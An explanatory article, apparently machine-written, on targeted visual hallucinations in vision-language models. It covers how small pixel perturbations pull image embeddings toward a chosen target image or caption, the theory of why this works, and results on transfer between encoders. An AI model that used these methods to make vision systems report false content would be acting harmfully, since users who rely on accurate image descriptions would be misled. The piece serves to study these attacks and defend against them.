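# Targeted visual hallucinations caused by adversarial changes to image embeddings

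## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what a targeted hallucination is

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. Its vision encoder, a neural network, turns the image into embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that represent what the image shows. A language model writes the answer from the embeddings and the prompt. Someone who has the encoder's weights can change an image's pixels slightly, often too little for a viewer to notice, so that its embeddings are close to those of a different image. The language model then tends to describe the different image. If the attacker chose the false object or scene in advance, the result is a targeted visual hallucination.

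In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered a photograph of a dog on sunlit stone steps, changing no colour value by more than 1.6% of its range. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, then named a cat as the main object, confirmed that a cat was present and denied that there was a dog. Its longer description put a tabby cat on the stone steps. The same method achieved a replacement this complete in only 38% of 469 image pairs.

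### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA, an open model from 2023, has the simplest layout to follow, and *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) traces an image through it. A preprocessing step crops the picture to a square, resizes it and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches. The encoder is a vision transformer, a design introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Transformers are the kind of network behind language models, and a vision transformer takes a sequence of image patches instead of a sequence of words. Each patch starts as its own vector. Each layer of the encoder then mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch showing a dog's ear ends up carrying some information about the rest of the dog.

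A connector converts these vectors to the length of the language model's word vectors. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper that introduced LLaVA, the connector is a single matrix multiplication. Its output is 576 visual tokens, which the program puts in front of the vectors for the user's question. The language model then continues the sequence one piece of text at a time.

Qwen3-VL has the same three modules, with more connections between the encoder and the language model. Its connector merges each 2×2 block of patches into one visual token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the connector converts the 4,608 numbers for each block into 4,096. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, a technique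 called DeepStack. The language model therefore receives four streams of visual tokens, and a token's position in a stream always corresponds to the same block of the image, whatever the image shows.

The language model receives an image only as visual tokens and has no access to the pixels, so two images with identical tokens would get identical answers to every question, apart from randomness in how the model picks its words. An attacker rarely gets identical tokens, but similar ones can be enough to produce the same answer.

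### Why images and captions share a space

LLaVA's encoder comes from CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built at OpenAI. They collected 400 million images with their captions from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes a similarity for all N×N combinations of image and caption. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training pushes up the similarity of the N true pairs and pushes down that of the N²−N mismatches. With uᵢ for the i-th image vector and vⱼ for the j-th caption vector, both scaled to length 1, and sᵢⱼ = uᵢ·vⱼ/τ, the loss is

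L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The left-hand logarithm measures how well the model picks out the caption that belongs to image i, and the right-hand one measures how well it picks out the image that belongs to caption i. The number τ controls how sharply the loss penalizes near misses, and training adjusts it along with the model's weights. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion mismatched pairs per step. They first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned far more slowly.

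After this training, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have vectors that are close together. The model can then classify pictures without further training by embedding the names of the classes and picking the one closest to the image. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

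The loss only requires each image to match its own caption better than the others in the batch, so one would expect the encoder to be less reliable on details that captions seldom mention. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) found natural examples consistent with this in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They searched the COCO photo collection for pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 in CLIP but at most 0.55 in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. OpenAI's GPT-4V failed 204 of the 800 questions they wrote around such pairs. OpenAI has not published the model's encoder, so the link to CLIP is suggestive at most. The photos were unaltered, so images with different content can have similar embeddings even without an attack.

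CLIP's loss compares pooled embeddings, which represent a whole image as a single vector, while LLaVA's language model receives the patch vectors. This difference matters for nearly every attack because matching a target picture's pooled embedding does not guarantee matching its visual tokens.

Developers reuse such encoders because their outputs are already aligned with language. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compared a language-aligned encoder with DINOv3, a strong encoder trained without captions, and found that DINOv3 learned slowly once attached to the language model. Reusing an encoder also saves compute. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) built 210 models from 70 encoders and three language models without training the encoders. It trained only the connector at first, then the connector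 and the language model together. Many newer models start from SigLIP, a relative of CLIP that scores each image-caption pair separately and so does not need to compare the whole batch. Its successor, *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), added captioning and image-only training objectives.

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a model inherits the weaknesses of the encoder it borrows, however well its developers have trained the language model to behave. How far this holds depends on the model. Yang and colleagues left their encoders unchanged. Alibaba's team started with SigLIP 2 weights for Qwen3-VL, trained only the connector in a short first phase, and then updated the whole model, including the encoder, over three longer phases that together used about 2.1 trillion tokens of data. The weaknesses of Qwen3-VL's encoder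 may therefore differ from those of the original SigLIP 2 encoder.

### What the attacker changes

The attacker normally controls only the image file. Given a source image x, a target image t and the encoder f, the attacker looks for a pixel change δ that makes f(x+δ) as close as possible to f(t), while no entry of δ exceeds a limit ε in magnitude.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, use one of the simplest versions of the procedure. They compute the target's embedding once. Then they compute the current image's embedding, measure its mean squared distance from the target's, and change every colour value slightly in the direction that would shrink that distance. They limit each value's total change from the original to ε, and repeat these steps 50 times. The language model isn't involved, and the encoders in their four test models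 hold between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters, so the attack takes much less computation than one that computes gradients through the whole model. It does need the encoder's weights, which makes it a white-box attack. If a model's weights are hidden, an attacker has to compute the change on a similar open encoder and hope that it also works on the hidden one.

Researchers sometimes edit the vectors directly rather than the pixels. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured one object in a photograph from red to blue, then inserted that object's features from the recoloured version into the model's run on the original photograph. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, inserting the features into the main stream of visual tokens changed 65–74% of the answers about the object's colour, while inserting them into the DeepStack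 streams changed none. In the original DeepStack model, inserting them into the main stream changed 5% of the answers, and inserting them into the later streams changed 63%.

This experiment tests fairly directly how the language model depends on its visual tokens. It provides no evidence about attacks, because someone editing the vectors can set them to any value, while an attacker can only reach vectors that a small change to the pixels can produce.

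### Budgets and image quality

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as three colour values (red, green and blue), each a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most 4 levels, or 1.6% of the range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. A budget of 1/255 lets each value move by at most one level. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, and in practice an attack may alter nearly all of them.

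Two other measures describe how close the altered image is to the original. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares the largest possible pixel value with the mean squared pixel difference, on a logarithmic scale in decibels. A higher PSNR means the two images are closer. SSIM (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small windows, and equals 1 for identical images.

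A budget sets a floor under PSNR, which an image reaches only if every value moves by the full amount:

| Budget ε | Largest change, in levels of 255 | Share of range | Lowest possible PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1 | 0.4% | 48 dB |
| 4/255 | 4 | 1.6% | 36 dB |
| 8/255 | 8 | 3.1% | 30 dB |
| 16/255 | 16 | 6.3% | 24 dB |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 5% | 26 dB |
| 0.20 | 51 | 20% | 14 dB |

The last two rows are included because papers express budgets in different ways. Zini and colleagues tested 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and their smallest budget is three times the one used in the dog and cat example. They describe their perturbations as imperceptible, which is plausible for many photographs at 0.05, but a budget of 0.20 allows changes of 51 levels, which anyone could see. Testing whether a perturbation is visible requires showing the images to people.

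### Ordinary errors, disrupted answers and chosen objects

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the image, even without an attack. Huang and colleagues call a response a visual hallucination when it contains factually incorrect details about the image. They define an existence error as either omitting an object that is in the image or reporting one that is not. In ordinary hallucinations, nobody chooses what the model gets wrong, and the error often fits the scene, such as an object that usually appears in that kind of room.

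In an untargeted attack, the attacker alters the image only to make the answer wrong, pushing the embedding away from where it started and accepting whatever description results. A targeted attack has to move the embedding to a particular place, which is much harder. Zini and colleagues ran both kinds on the same source images. At the 0.05 budget, their untargeted attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models, where success meant that a separate language model judged the new description to differ in content from the old one. Their targeted attack, which had to produce a description matching a randomly chosen target image, succeeded between 1.6% and 47% of the time, depending on the model and the budget. In one success, a model described an image of a military tank as an ambulance.

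Phi-3.5-Vision is the exception in those results. The untargeted attack disrupted it 93% of the time at the smallest budget, but the targeted attack's success rate stayed at about 2% even at the largest. Zini and colleagues interpret this as robustness. The low rate could as easily reflect a weak attack, since the method was simple and ran for 50 steps. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument about budgets of 4/255 and below, where models had looked safe until someone developed a stronger attack.

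Making a model print a chosen sentence is not quite a targeted hallucination either. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Luke Bailey and others in which LLaVA produced a fixed string 94% of the time with a perturbation budget of 4/255, but did not consistently assert a false fact under the same budget. The useful test is to ask several different questions about the same altered image. In the dog and cat case, the model had to name the cat, confirm it when asked and deny the dog, each in a fresh conversation.

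Targeted hallucinations are also harder to catch than disrupted answers, which may be vague or odd enough to make a person look again. A fluent but false description of a cat gives no such hint. The word "hallucination" fits these attacks a little awkwardly. In an ordinary hallucination, the language model may add something that its visual tokens do not support. In a successful targeted attack, the words can match the tokens quite well, but the tokens no longer match the picture. Cross-modal grounding, the dependence of a model's words on what is in the image, can therefore fail either between the image and the tokens or between the tokens and the words.

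### Origins in image classifiers

Adversarial changes to images are older than vision-language models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change could make a classifier mislabel an image, and that the same change could make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify it too. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to produce such images and an explanation for why classifiers mislabel them.

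*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) targeted the network's representation of an image rather than its label. The method takes a source image and a "guide" image, then searches, without using labels, for an image within 10 levels of the source whose activations at a chosen layer are as close as possible to the guide's. For 100 random pairs on the classifier CaffeNet, no altered image kept its source's label and 95% took the guide's. For attacks on other networks, 97% to 100% took the guide's label. The altered image's representation was often the nearest neighbour of the guide's, and it resembled an ordinary photograph's on the statistical checks the paper applied. Networks other than the one an image was made for misclassified 54% of these images on average, but usually not as the guide's class.

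This work is old, and its networks were small classifiers that could only choose from a fixed list of labels, but the optimisation problem has barely changed. Zhang and colleagues took token-by-token matching from Sabour and colleagues and applied it to all the visual tokens that the language model receives.

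## Theory: why small pixel changes can move an embedding far

A budget of 4/255 is often too small for a viewer to notice, yet it was enough to make Qwen3-VL describe a dog as a cat. Research on image classifiers offers two main explanations. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an image has so many values that tiny changes to all of them add up. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that photographs contain faint patterns that help a model tell objects apart but that people do not use. Both explanations apply to vision encoders, but researchers developed them on classifiers, and some of the reasoning changes when the output is an embedding.

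### Many small changes add up

The simplest example is a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If w is the list of weights and η is the change to the image, the output changes by w·η. If no entry of η may exceed ε in absolute value, the output increases most when every value with a positive weight is raised by ε and every value with a negative weight is lowered by ε. The increase is then εmn, where n is the number of values and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

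A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of these values, every weight has size 0.001, and each value can change by up to 4/255, or about 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1. The aligned change, which moves every value by the full 0.0157 in the direction that raises the output, shifts the output by 0.0157 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 2.36. If the direction is random for each value, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift is 0.0157 × 0.001 × √150,528, or about 0.006. The aligned change is about 388 times as effective, although both changes alter every value by the same amount. Equal weights give the largest possible ratio. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the ratio falls to about 310.

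Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of them after the aligned change. The calculation is only approximate for deeper networks, but the aligned change still made one misclassify 89.4% of the digits. Training with random noise of the same size reduced that error only to 86.2%, while training on aligned changes reduced it to 17.9%.

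Moving an embedding to a chosen place is harder than raising one output. Each number in a 1,024-number embedding has its own set of weights, and a pixel change that aligns with one set will usually not align with the others. Goodfellow and colleagues noted the same obstacle for classifiers with many classes. Working out which embeddings an attacker can reach requires considering all the weights together.

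### The Jacobian and its null space

Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) did this for real encoders in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*. They mainly tested the image encoder of ImageBind, a model that places images, text and other inputs in one embedding space. The encoder is a large CLIP-type vision transformer that turns an image's 150,528 values into a pooled embedding of 1,024 numbers.

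At any given image x₀, the encoder f has a Jacobian J, a table with 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. Each entry gives the rate at which one embedding number changes as one pixel value changes, so each row plays the part of w in the linear unit. For a small change Δx,

f(x₀ + Δx) ≈ f(x₀) + JΔx

Singular value decomposition finds up to 1,024 pixel patterns at right angles to one another and ranks them by singular value, which measures how far the embedding moves per unit of change along a pattern. Salman and colleagues call the space spanned by these patterns the normal space. Everything at right angles to it is the null space, where a small change does not move the embedding. The null space has at least 150,528 − 1,024 = 149,504 dimensions, more than 99% of the total.

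A toy encoder that maps three pixels to two embedding numbers illustrates both spaces. The first embedding number is 10 times the difference between pixels 1 and 2, and the second is pixel 3. The Jacobian has rows (10, −10, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with singular values of about 14.1 and 1.

| Change to the three pixels | Largest change to a pixel | Shift in the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| (0.01, −0.01, 0) | 0.01 | (0.2, 0) |
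| (0, 0, 0.01) | 0.01 | (0, 0.01) |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 0.4 | (0, 0) |

The images (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.9, 0.5) look quite different but share the embedding (0, 0.5). A far smaller change in the direction the encoder amplifies moves the embedding by 0.2.

Salman and colleagues measured how uneven a real encoder is by estimating its directional Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the embedding moves along a given line through the image. The constant was consistently small for 10,000 random directions drawn from the null space. The directions their attack followed had values about four orders of magnitude larger than the null-space directions and about two orders larger than fully random directions.

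The second of those gaps fits the arithmetic of the linear unit. If the encoder amplified only one pattern, a random direction would be about 388 times weaker than the best one. If it amplified all 1,024 patterns equally, the ratio would be about 12. A ratio near 100 corresponds to roughly 15 equally strong patterns. This crude estimate agrees with the plotted singular values, in which a few directions dominate.

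### Steering towards a target

To make image x embed like a target t, Salman and colleagues minimise the embedding-matching loss, a squared distance like the one Zini and colleagues used:

L(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖²

The loss gradient is Jᵀ(f(x) − f(t)), where f(x) − f(t) is the remaining gap between the embeddings. Each step moves the pixels slightly against the gradient. The gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows, so it lies in the normal space, and no part of a step is a change the encoder would ignore.

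In the toy encoder, suppose both numbers in the target's embedding are 0.2 higher than in the source's. The gradient is (−2, 2, −0.2), so a step raises pixel 1, lowers pixel 2 by the same amount, and raises pixel 3 by a tenth as much. An exact match needs the change (0.01, −0.01, 0.2). With a budget of 0.0157, the attacker can match the first number completely but close less than a tenth of the gap in the second.

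The example suggests that a targeted attack requires the difference between the source and target embeddings to lie mostly along directions the encoder amplifies. One large singular value in the Jacobian is enough for an untargeted attack, which can push the embedding in whichever direction it moves fastest. The alignment requirement could partly explain why attacks succeed on some image pairs and fail on others at the same budget, and why the untargeted attacks of Zini and colleagues worked much more often than their targeted ones.

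Salman and colleagues matched embeddings on every image they tried, from ImageNet, COCO and Google's Open Images, and repeated the procedure on other vision transformers, including BEiT and Swin. The search took around 25,000 steps with a step size of 0.001 and around 3,000 with a step size of 0.09. Their loss set no fixed limit on pixel changes, but they observed that the average pixel difference stayed very small. This is evidence that small pixel changes that reach a distant embedding are common, but it does not show how often the method would succeed under a limit of 4/255 or any other limit.

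### How good is the linear approximation?

The Jacobian describes an encoder exactly only at the image where it is computed. Salman and colleagues argue that it stays useful over a wider area because transformers are close to piecewise linear. They describe each layer as containing a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The input space of a network built only from ReLUs and matrix multiplications divides into regions, and the network is exactly linear within each one.

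Real vision transformers are not piecewise linear. The original design by Dosovitskiy and colleagues used GELU, a smooth curve that resembles ReLU, and encoders that keep it have no exactly linear regions. Even with ReLU, the softmax that computes attention weights is nonlinear, as Salman and colleagues acknowledge. Much of the argument still holds, because a smooth function also has a Jacobian at every point, but we need to check how far from the image the linear approximation can be trusted.

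Their own evidence supports this. The rates they measured along the leading patterns agreed with the singular values, and in one example the embedding's similarity to its starting point changed roughly in proportion to how far the image had moved from the original to the matched version.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found much less support for the linear explanation in small ReLU classifiers. They developed a way to compute every point along a straight line where a network switches from one linear piece to the next. Lines from test images to versions altered by the method of Goodfellow and colleagues crossed many pieces, usually more than lines in random directions did. Crossing many pieces would not matter if their slopes were similar, so they also compared the gradients. The gradient at the original image differed from those along the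 line by more than 250% on average. They concluded that the core assumption of the linear explanation is false.

That rules out using one gradient to predict what such a network will do across the whole budget. It weakens the addition argument less, because an iterative attack recomputes the gradient at each step and needs the approximation to hold only over that step. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces along the same distance. If robust networks are the more linear ones, linearity itself can't be what makes a network fragile. The steepness of the slopes, which the Jacobian's singular values measure, is a better candidate. This comparison is tentative, though, because one study used small classifiers and the other used a transformer with 630 million parameters.

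### Collisions in embeddings and in visual tokens

Any continuous function with more inputs than outputs gives the same output for some different inputs. Pooled image embeddings therefore always have collisions, whatever activation function the encoder uses and however well it is trained. Many collisions are desirable, since an encoder should give a dog nearly the same embedding in slightly brighter light. But some are between a picture of a dog and a picture of a cat, and an attacker can reach one by changing each pixel value by a few levels. Counting dimensions proves that collisions exist, but it doesn't show how close the colliding images are or which objects they confuse.

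The counting argument also breaks down for the vectors that a language model reads. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, one visual token covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, and consists of 4,096 numbers. The outputs outnumber the inputs even before adding the three DeepStack streams, so a null space is not guaranteed, and there may be no two different images with the same tokens. An attacker trying to match all the tokens has more numbers to fit than pixel values to adjust, so an exact match will usually be impossible. How close the attacker can get has to be measured, because it depends on how many pixel patterns the encoder barely responds to and how strongly it responds to the rest.

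Salman and colleagues claim that images with matched embeddings will look the same to any model that builds on the embedding. This holds for a model that reads the pooled embedding they matched, but LLaVA's language model reads patch vectors, which the result doesn't cover. They tested success with ImageBind's own classification, which compares the pooled embedding with the embeddings of text labels, so an image with a matched embedding passes almost automatically. Their follow-up paper, *Unaligning Everything* (2024), uses the same check with texts as targets. Neither paper shows that a language model would describe the target, answer questions about it or deny that the original object is there.

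### Losing the real object inside the model

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues (2026), in *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models*, applied the same mathematics to layers throughout the model, including those of the language model, but focused on the smallest singular values. Each layer multiplies its incoming vectors by matrices, and each matrix nearly erases anything that lies along the directions with the smallest singular values. If an altered image pushes the vectors into those directions, the real content fades as it passes through.

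Their attack maximises both the difference between the clean and altered vectors at every layer and the share of each vector's squared length that falls in the weakest directions of selected matrices. They ran 1,000 optimisation steps on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, asked the model "What is shown in the image?" and scored how far the answer drifted from the original. On Qwen2.5-VL, including the second quantity lowered one measure of similarity in meaning by a further 8–20% compared with the best rival attack. The gain was at most 7.5% on LLaVA-1.5 and at most 0.8% on Google's Gemma 3. Qwen2.5-VL also had the highest proportion of near-zero singular values and Gemma 3 the lowest, which is the order the theory predicts.

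Three models are too few to establish that relationship, and the researchers chose to target the layers that gave the strongest attack on a small validation set. It is more telling that untargeted attacks without the extra term also tended to push vectors towards the weak directions.

These attacks are untargeted, so the work explains at most half of how a targeted hallucination happens. Weakening the evidence for the dog would make an answer vague or wrong, but for the model to report a tabby cat on the steps, the altered image must also produce vectors that later layers process as a cat.

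### Patterns that predict and that people do not use

The arithmetic doesn't explain why an encoder would be sensitive to invisible patterns. Ilyas and colleagues argue that it is sensitive to them because they are useful. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, and call it useful if the number correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if that correlation survives the worst change the attacker's budget allows, and non-robust if the attacker can destroy or reverse it.

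Suppose one pixel's value averages 0.51 in photographs of dogs and 0.49 in photographs of cats, and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.005 in each group. A rule that guesses "dog" above 0.50 is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who can change the pixel by at most 0.0157 can fool the rule on about 87% of dog photographs by lowering the value by that much. People wouldn't see the difference between 0.51 and 0.49, but training that rewards accuracy encourages a model to use it.

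Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain such features. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled throughout. They trained new classifiers on this set and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, using CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes.

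| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photos | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet test photos |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class, labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class in a fixed order, labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row's training set, each kind of visible object always has the same wrong label, so a classifier that learned from visible objects would get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. Yet the classifiers scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing scores 10%, so the alterations must have carried information about the classes they imitated.

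There are objections. Gabriel Goh found that a little of the accuracy in the random-label version comes from visible features that leak into the altered images. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial images that fool a classifier but teach nothing to another classifier trained on them, so some attacks exploit defects alone. Ilyas and colleagues accept both findings and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause of adversarial examples. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the research groups that examined the work in the journal *Distill*, including initial sceptics, replicated and extended its results.

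In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used what is in effect the embedding-matching loss. They changed the pixels of a starting picture until its vector at a classifier's second-to-last layer matched that of a chosen photograph. With an ordinary classifier, the result still looked more like the starting picture. When they used a classifier trained to resist attacks and started from random noise, the result resembled the chosen photograph. Both classifiers had the same architecture, so dimension counting applies equally to both. Whether images with matching embeddings also look alike therefore depends heavily on training.

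Ilyas and colleagues worked with class labels, while CLIP learns from captions. Extending their findings to CLIP seems a modest step, because CLIP's loss rewards any pattern that helps match an image with its caption, whether or not people can see it. But the equivalent experiment would train a new encoder on altered images paired with the captions of their targets, and the classifier results are not a substitute for it.

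Other theories compete with this one. Some mathematicians have shown that, for certain kinds of data in high dimensions, every classifier must be vulnerable. Ilyas and colleagues reply that people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, so this can't be the full explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap.

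### What the explanations predict about transfer

The most useful difference between the explanations is what they imply for an attacker who cannot see the model's weights. The Jacobian analysis describes one encoder at one image, so it is not enough by itself to predict whether such an attacker would succeed. Salman and colleagues succeeded on several encoders, but they ran a separate search on each, so their results do not show that one image can fool them all.

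Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial examples to transfer between models because models trained on similar data should learn similar weights and so give the same wrong answers. They made adversarial digits for one network and gave them to two simpler models. When the network and a linear classifier both misclassified a digit, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a very different model, which responds only near particular points in input space, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for linear behaviour being a major cause of transfer, but acknowledged that it does not explain every shared mistake.

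Ilyas and colleagues argue that attacks transfer between two models when both have learned the same non-robust features from the data. They therefore predicted that the architectures that learn best from the relabelled images would also be the most easily fooled by attacks made on the original network, and the five architectures they tested followed that pattern. Nakkiran's results also fit this explanation, since the images he designed not to transfer were useless for training.

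The two accounts are largely compatible. Small changes adding up over many pixels explain why a faint pattern can have a large effect, and the training data explain which patterns a model learns to respond to. But the accounts imply different remedies. If the form of the model were the main problem, changing the training images would not help much. Ilyas and colleagues filtered the CIFAR-10 training images to keep only what a robust classifier used, then trained an ordinary network on them with standard training. It classified 48% of test images correctly under a modest attack, compared with 4.5% for the same kind of network trained on the original images. This suggests that the data are the deeper cause, at least for classifiers.

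The feature account implies that an image altered to make one model report a cat will do the same to other models only to the extent that the change contains patterns their encoders also associate with cats. Changes that exploit one encoder's peculiarities might still disrupt another model's answer without producing the chosen object, as happened when the representation-matching images of Sabour and colleagues were tried on other networks. Computing the change on several encoders at once should help, because it favours patterns that they share.

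## Experiments on shared embedding spaces: matching an image to any text

CLIP and similar encoders place pictures and text in one embedding space, so an attacker who wants a photograph of a dog to pass for a cat can move its embedding towards that of the words "a photo of a cat", without needing a picture of a cat. Most of the experiments in this section measure how close an altered picture gets to a chosen caption, and whether programs that rely on this closeness, such as classifiers and search engines, then match the two. Most don't involve a model that answers questions.

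### The gap between pictures and captions

After CLIP's training, a picture and its caption may be each other's best match, but their vectors are usually still far apart. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions with CLIP. The pictures and captions fell in two separate regions, with centres 0.82 apart. Because all the vectors have length 1, the average cosine similarity between a picture and its own caption can be at most 1 − 0.82²/2, or about 0.66.

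Training leaves the gap in place because the gap barely affects the loss. Suppose every image vector contains the same offset +g/2, every caption vector contains −g/2, and g is at right angles to every direction in which images or captions differ. The offsets then lower the dot product of every image with every caption by the same amount, |g|²/4. The loss depends only on the differences between these products, so this amount cancels. The offset leaves less of the vector's fixed length for content, but a small τ magnifies the differences that remain. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* that under certain conditions training converges to a gap of this kind.

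Researchers disagree about how the gap starts. Liang and colleagues found that an encoder with random weights puts all its outputs in one narrow region, which differs from one set of random weights to another. In their account, the outputs of CLIP's two encoders start apart and training keeps them apart. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, tested this by giving two small image encoders identical starting weights and training them on differently distorted copies of the same handwritten digits. The two sets of vectors overlapped at first but separated when τ was low. Their centres ended up 0.75 apart at τ = 0.01, the value CLIP's training settles on, and 0.07 apart at τ = 0.09. A gap can therefore form without different starting weights, at least in encoders this small. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) also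 attributes the gap to the loss, in combination with a space of many dimensions.

A shared embedding space does not seem to need a gap between image and text embeddings to be useful. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO and added a few image-image and caption-caption pairs to the mismatched pairs that the loss pushes apart. This reduced the gap from 0.88 to 0.12, and the model still ranked a correct caption first for about 76% of the images.

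Because of this gap, few ordinary photographs lie near any caption in the embedding space. If an attacker alters a picture so that its embedding is close to a caption's, the picture will match that caption better than a genuine picture does.

### Adversarial Illusions

Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, showed how easily an attacker can get there. An adversarial illusion is an input that looks or sounds like the original to a person but has an embedding close to a target of a different type. With f as the image encoder, h as the text encoder and y as the target text, the attack minimises

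1 − cos( f(x+δ), h(y) )

while keeping every entry of δ within the budget ε. They ran 7,500 optimisation steps with full access to the encoder. The targets were ImageBind and AudioCLIP, another open model that embeds images, text and sound together.

The main test used 100 ImageNet photographs, each paired with a randomly chosen label written as "A photo of a …". An attack succeeded if the altered photograph's vector was closer to that label's vector than to any other candidate's.

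| Picture and label | ImageBind: similarity | ImageBind: classified as that label | AudioCLIP: similarity | AudioCLIP: classified as that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, true label | 0.29 | 67% | 0.14 | 27% |
| Original, target label | 0.09 | 0% | 0.07 | 1% |
| Altered by 1/255, target label | 0.57 | 93% | 0.36 | 90% |
| Altered by 4/255, target label | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 | 100% |
| Altered by 16/255, target label | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 | 100% |

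Changing each colour value by at most one level made a picture about twice as similar to a false label as ordinary pictures are to their true ones. Closeness in a shared embedding space is therefore poor evidence that an image and a text have the same content, and an unusually close match may even be a reason to suspect tampering.

The attack also worked on sound, even though ImageBind was not trained on pairs of sound and text. With a budget of 0.05, ImageBind gave every altered recording the attacker's label and retrieved the attacker's caption from a collection for 99% of them. With a budget of 0.01, the rates were 67% and 48%. On thermal images of streets, the attack always succeeded with budgets of 8/255 or more. The thermal test is weaker evidence, because it had only two labels ("Person" and "Street") and ImageBind already mislabeled 32% of the unaltered images.

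These results date from 2024 and come from small samples and encoders from 2023 or earlier. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) reran the released ImageBind illusions through an image generator and got nearly the same success rates. They then tested a defence that removed most of the effect.

### Illusions without the encoder's weights

To attack an encoder with hidden weights, Zhang, Jha and colleagues first made illusions on one model and tested them on others, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Illusions made on ImageBind always fooled a vision transformer from OpenCLIP, an open family of CLIP-type models, but never fooled an OpenCLIP model built on a ResNet, an older type of network. Illusions made on the ResNet model fooled AudioCLIP 88% of the time but never fooled ImageBind. Optimising each picture against both OpenCLIP models raised success to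 100% on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. This fits the idea that attacks transfer through patterns that several encoders share.

However, the targets were closely related to the surrogates. ImageBind's image encoder came from a pre-trained CLIP-type vision transformer, and AudioCLIP's came from a ResNet version of CLIP. The AudioCLIP figures are also for a partly trained checkpoint that was probably still close to CLIP, and illusions did not transfer to the final checkpoint.

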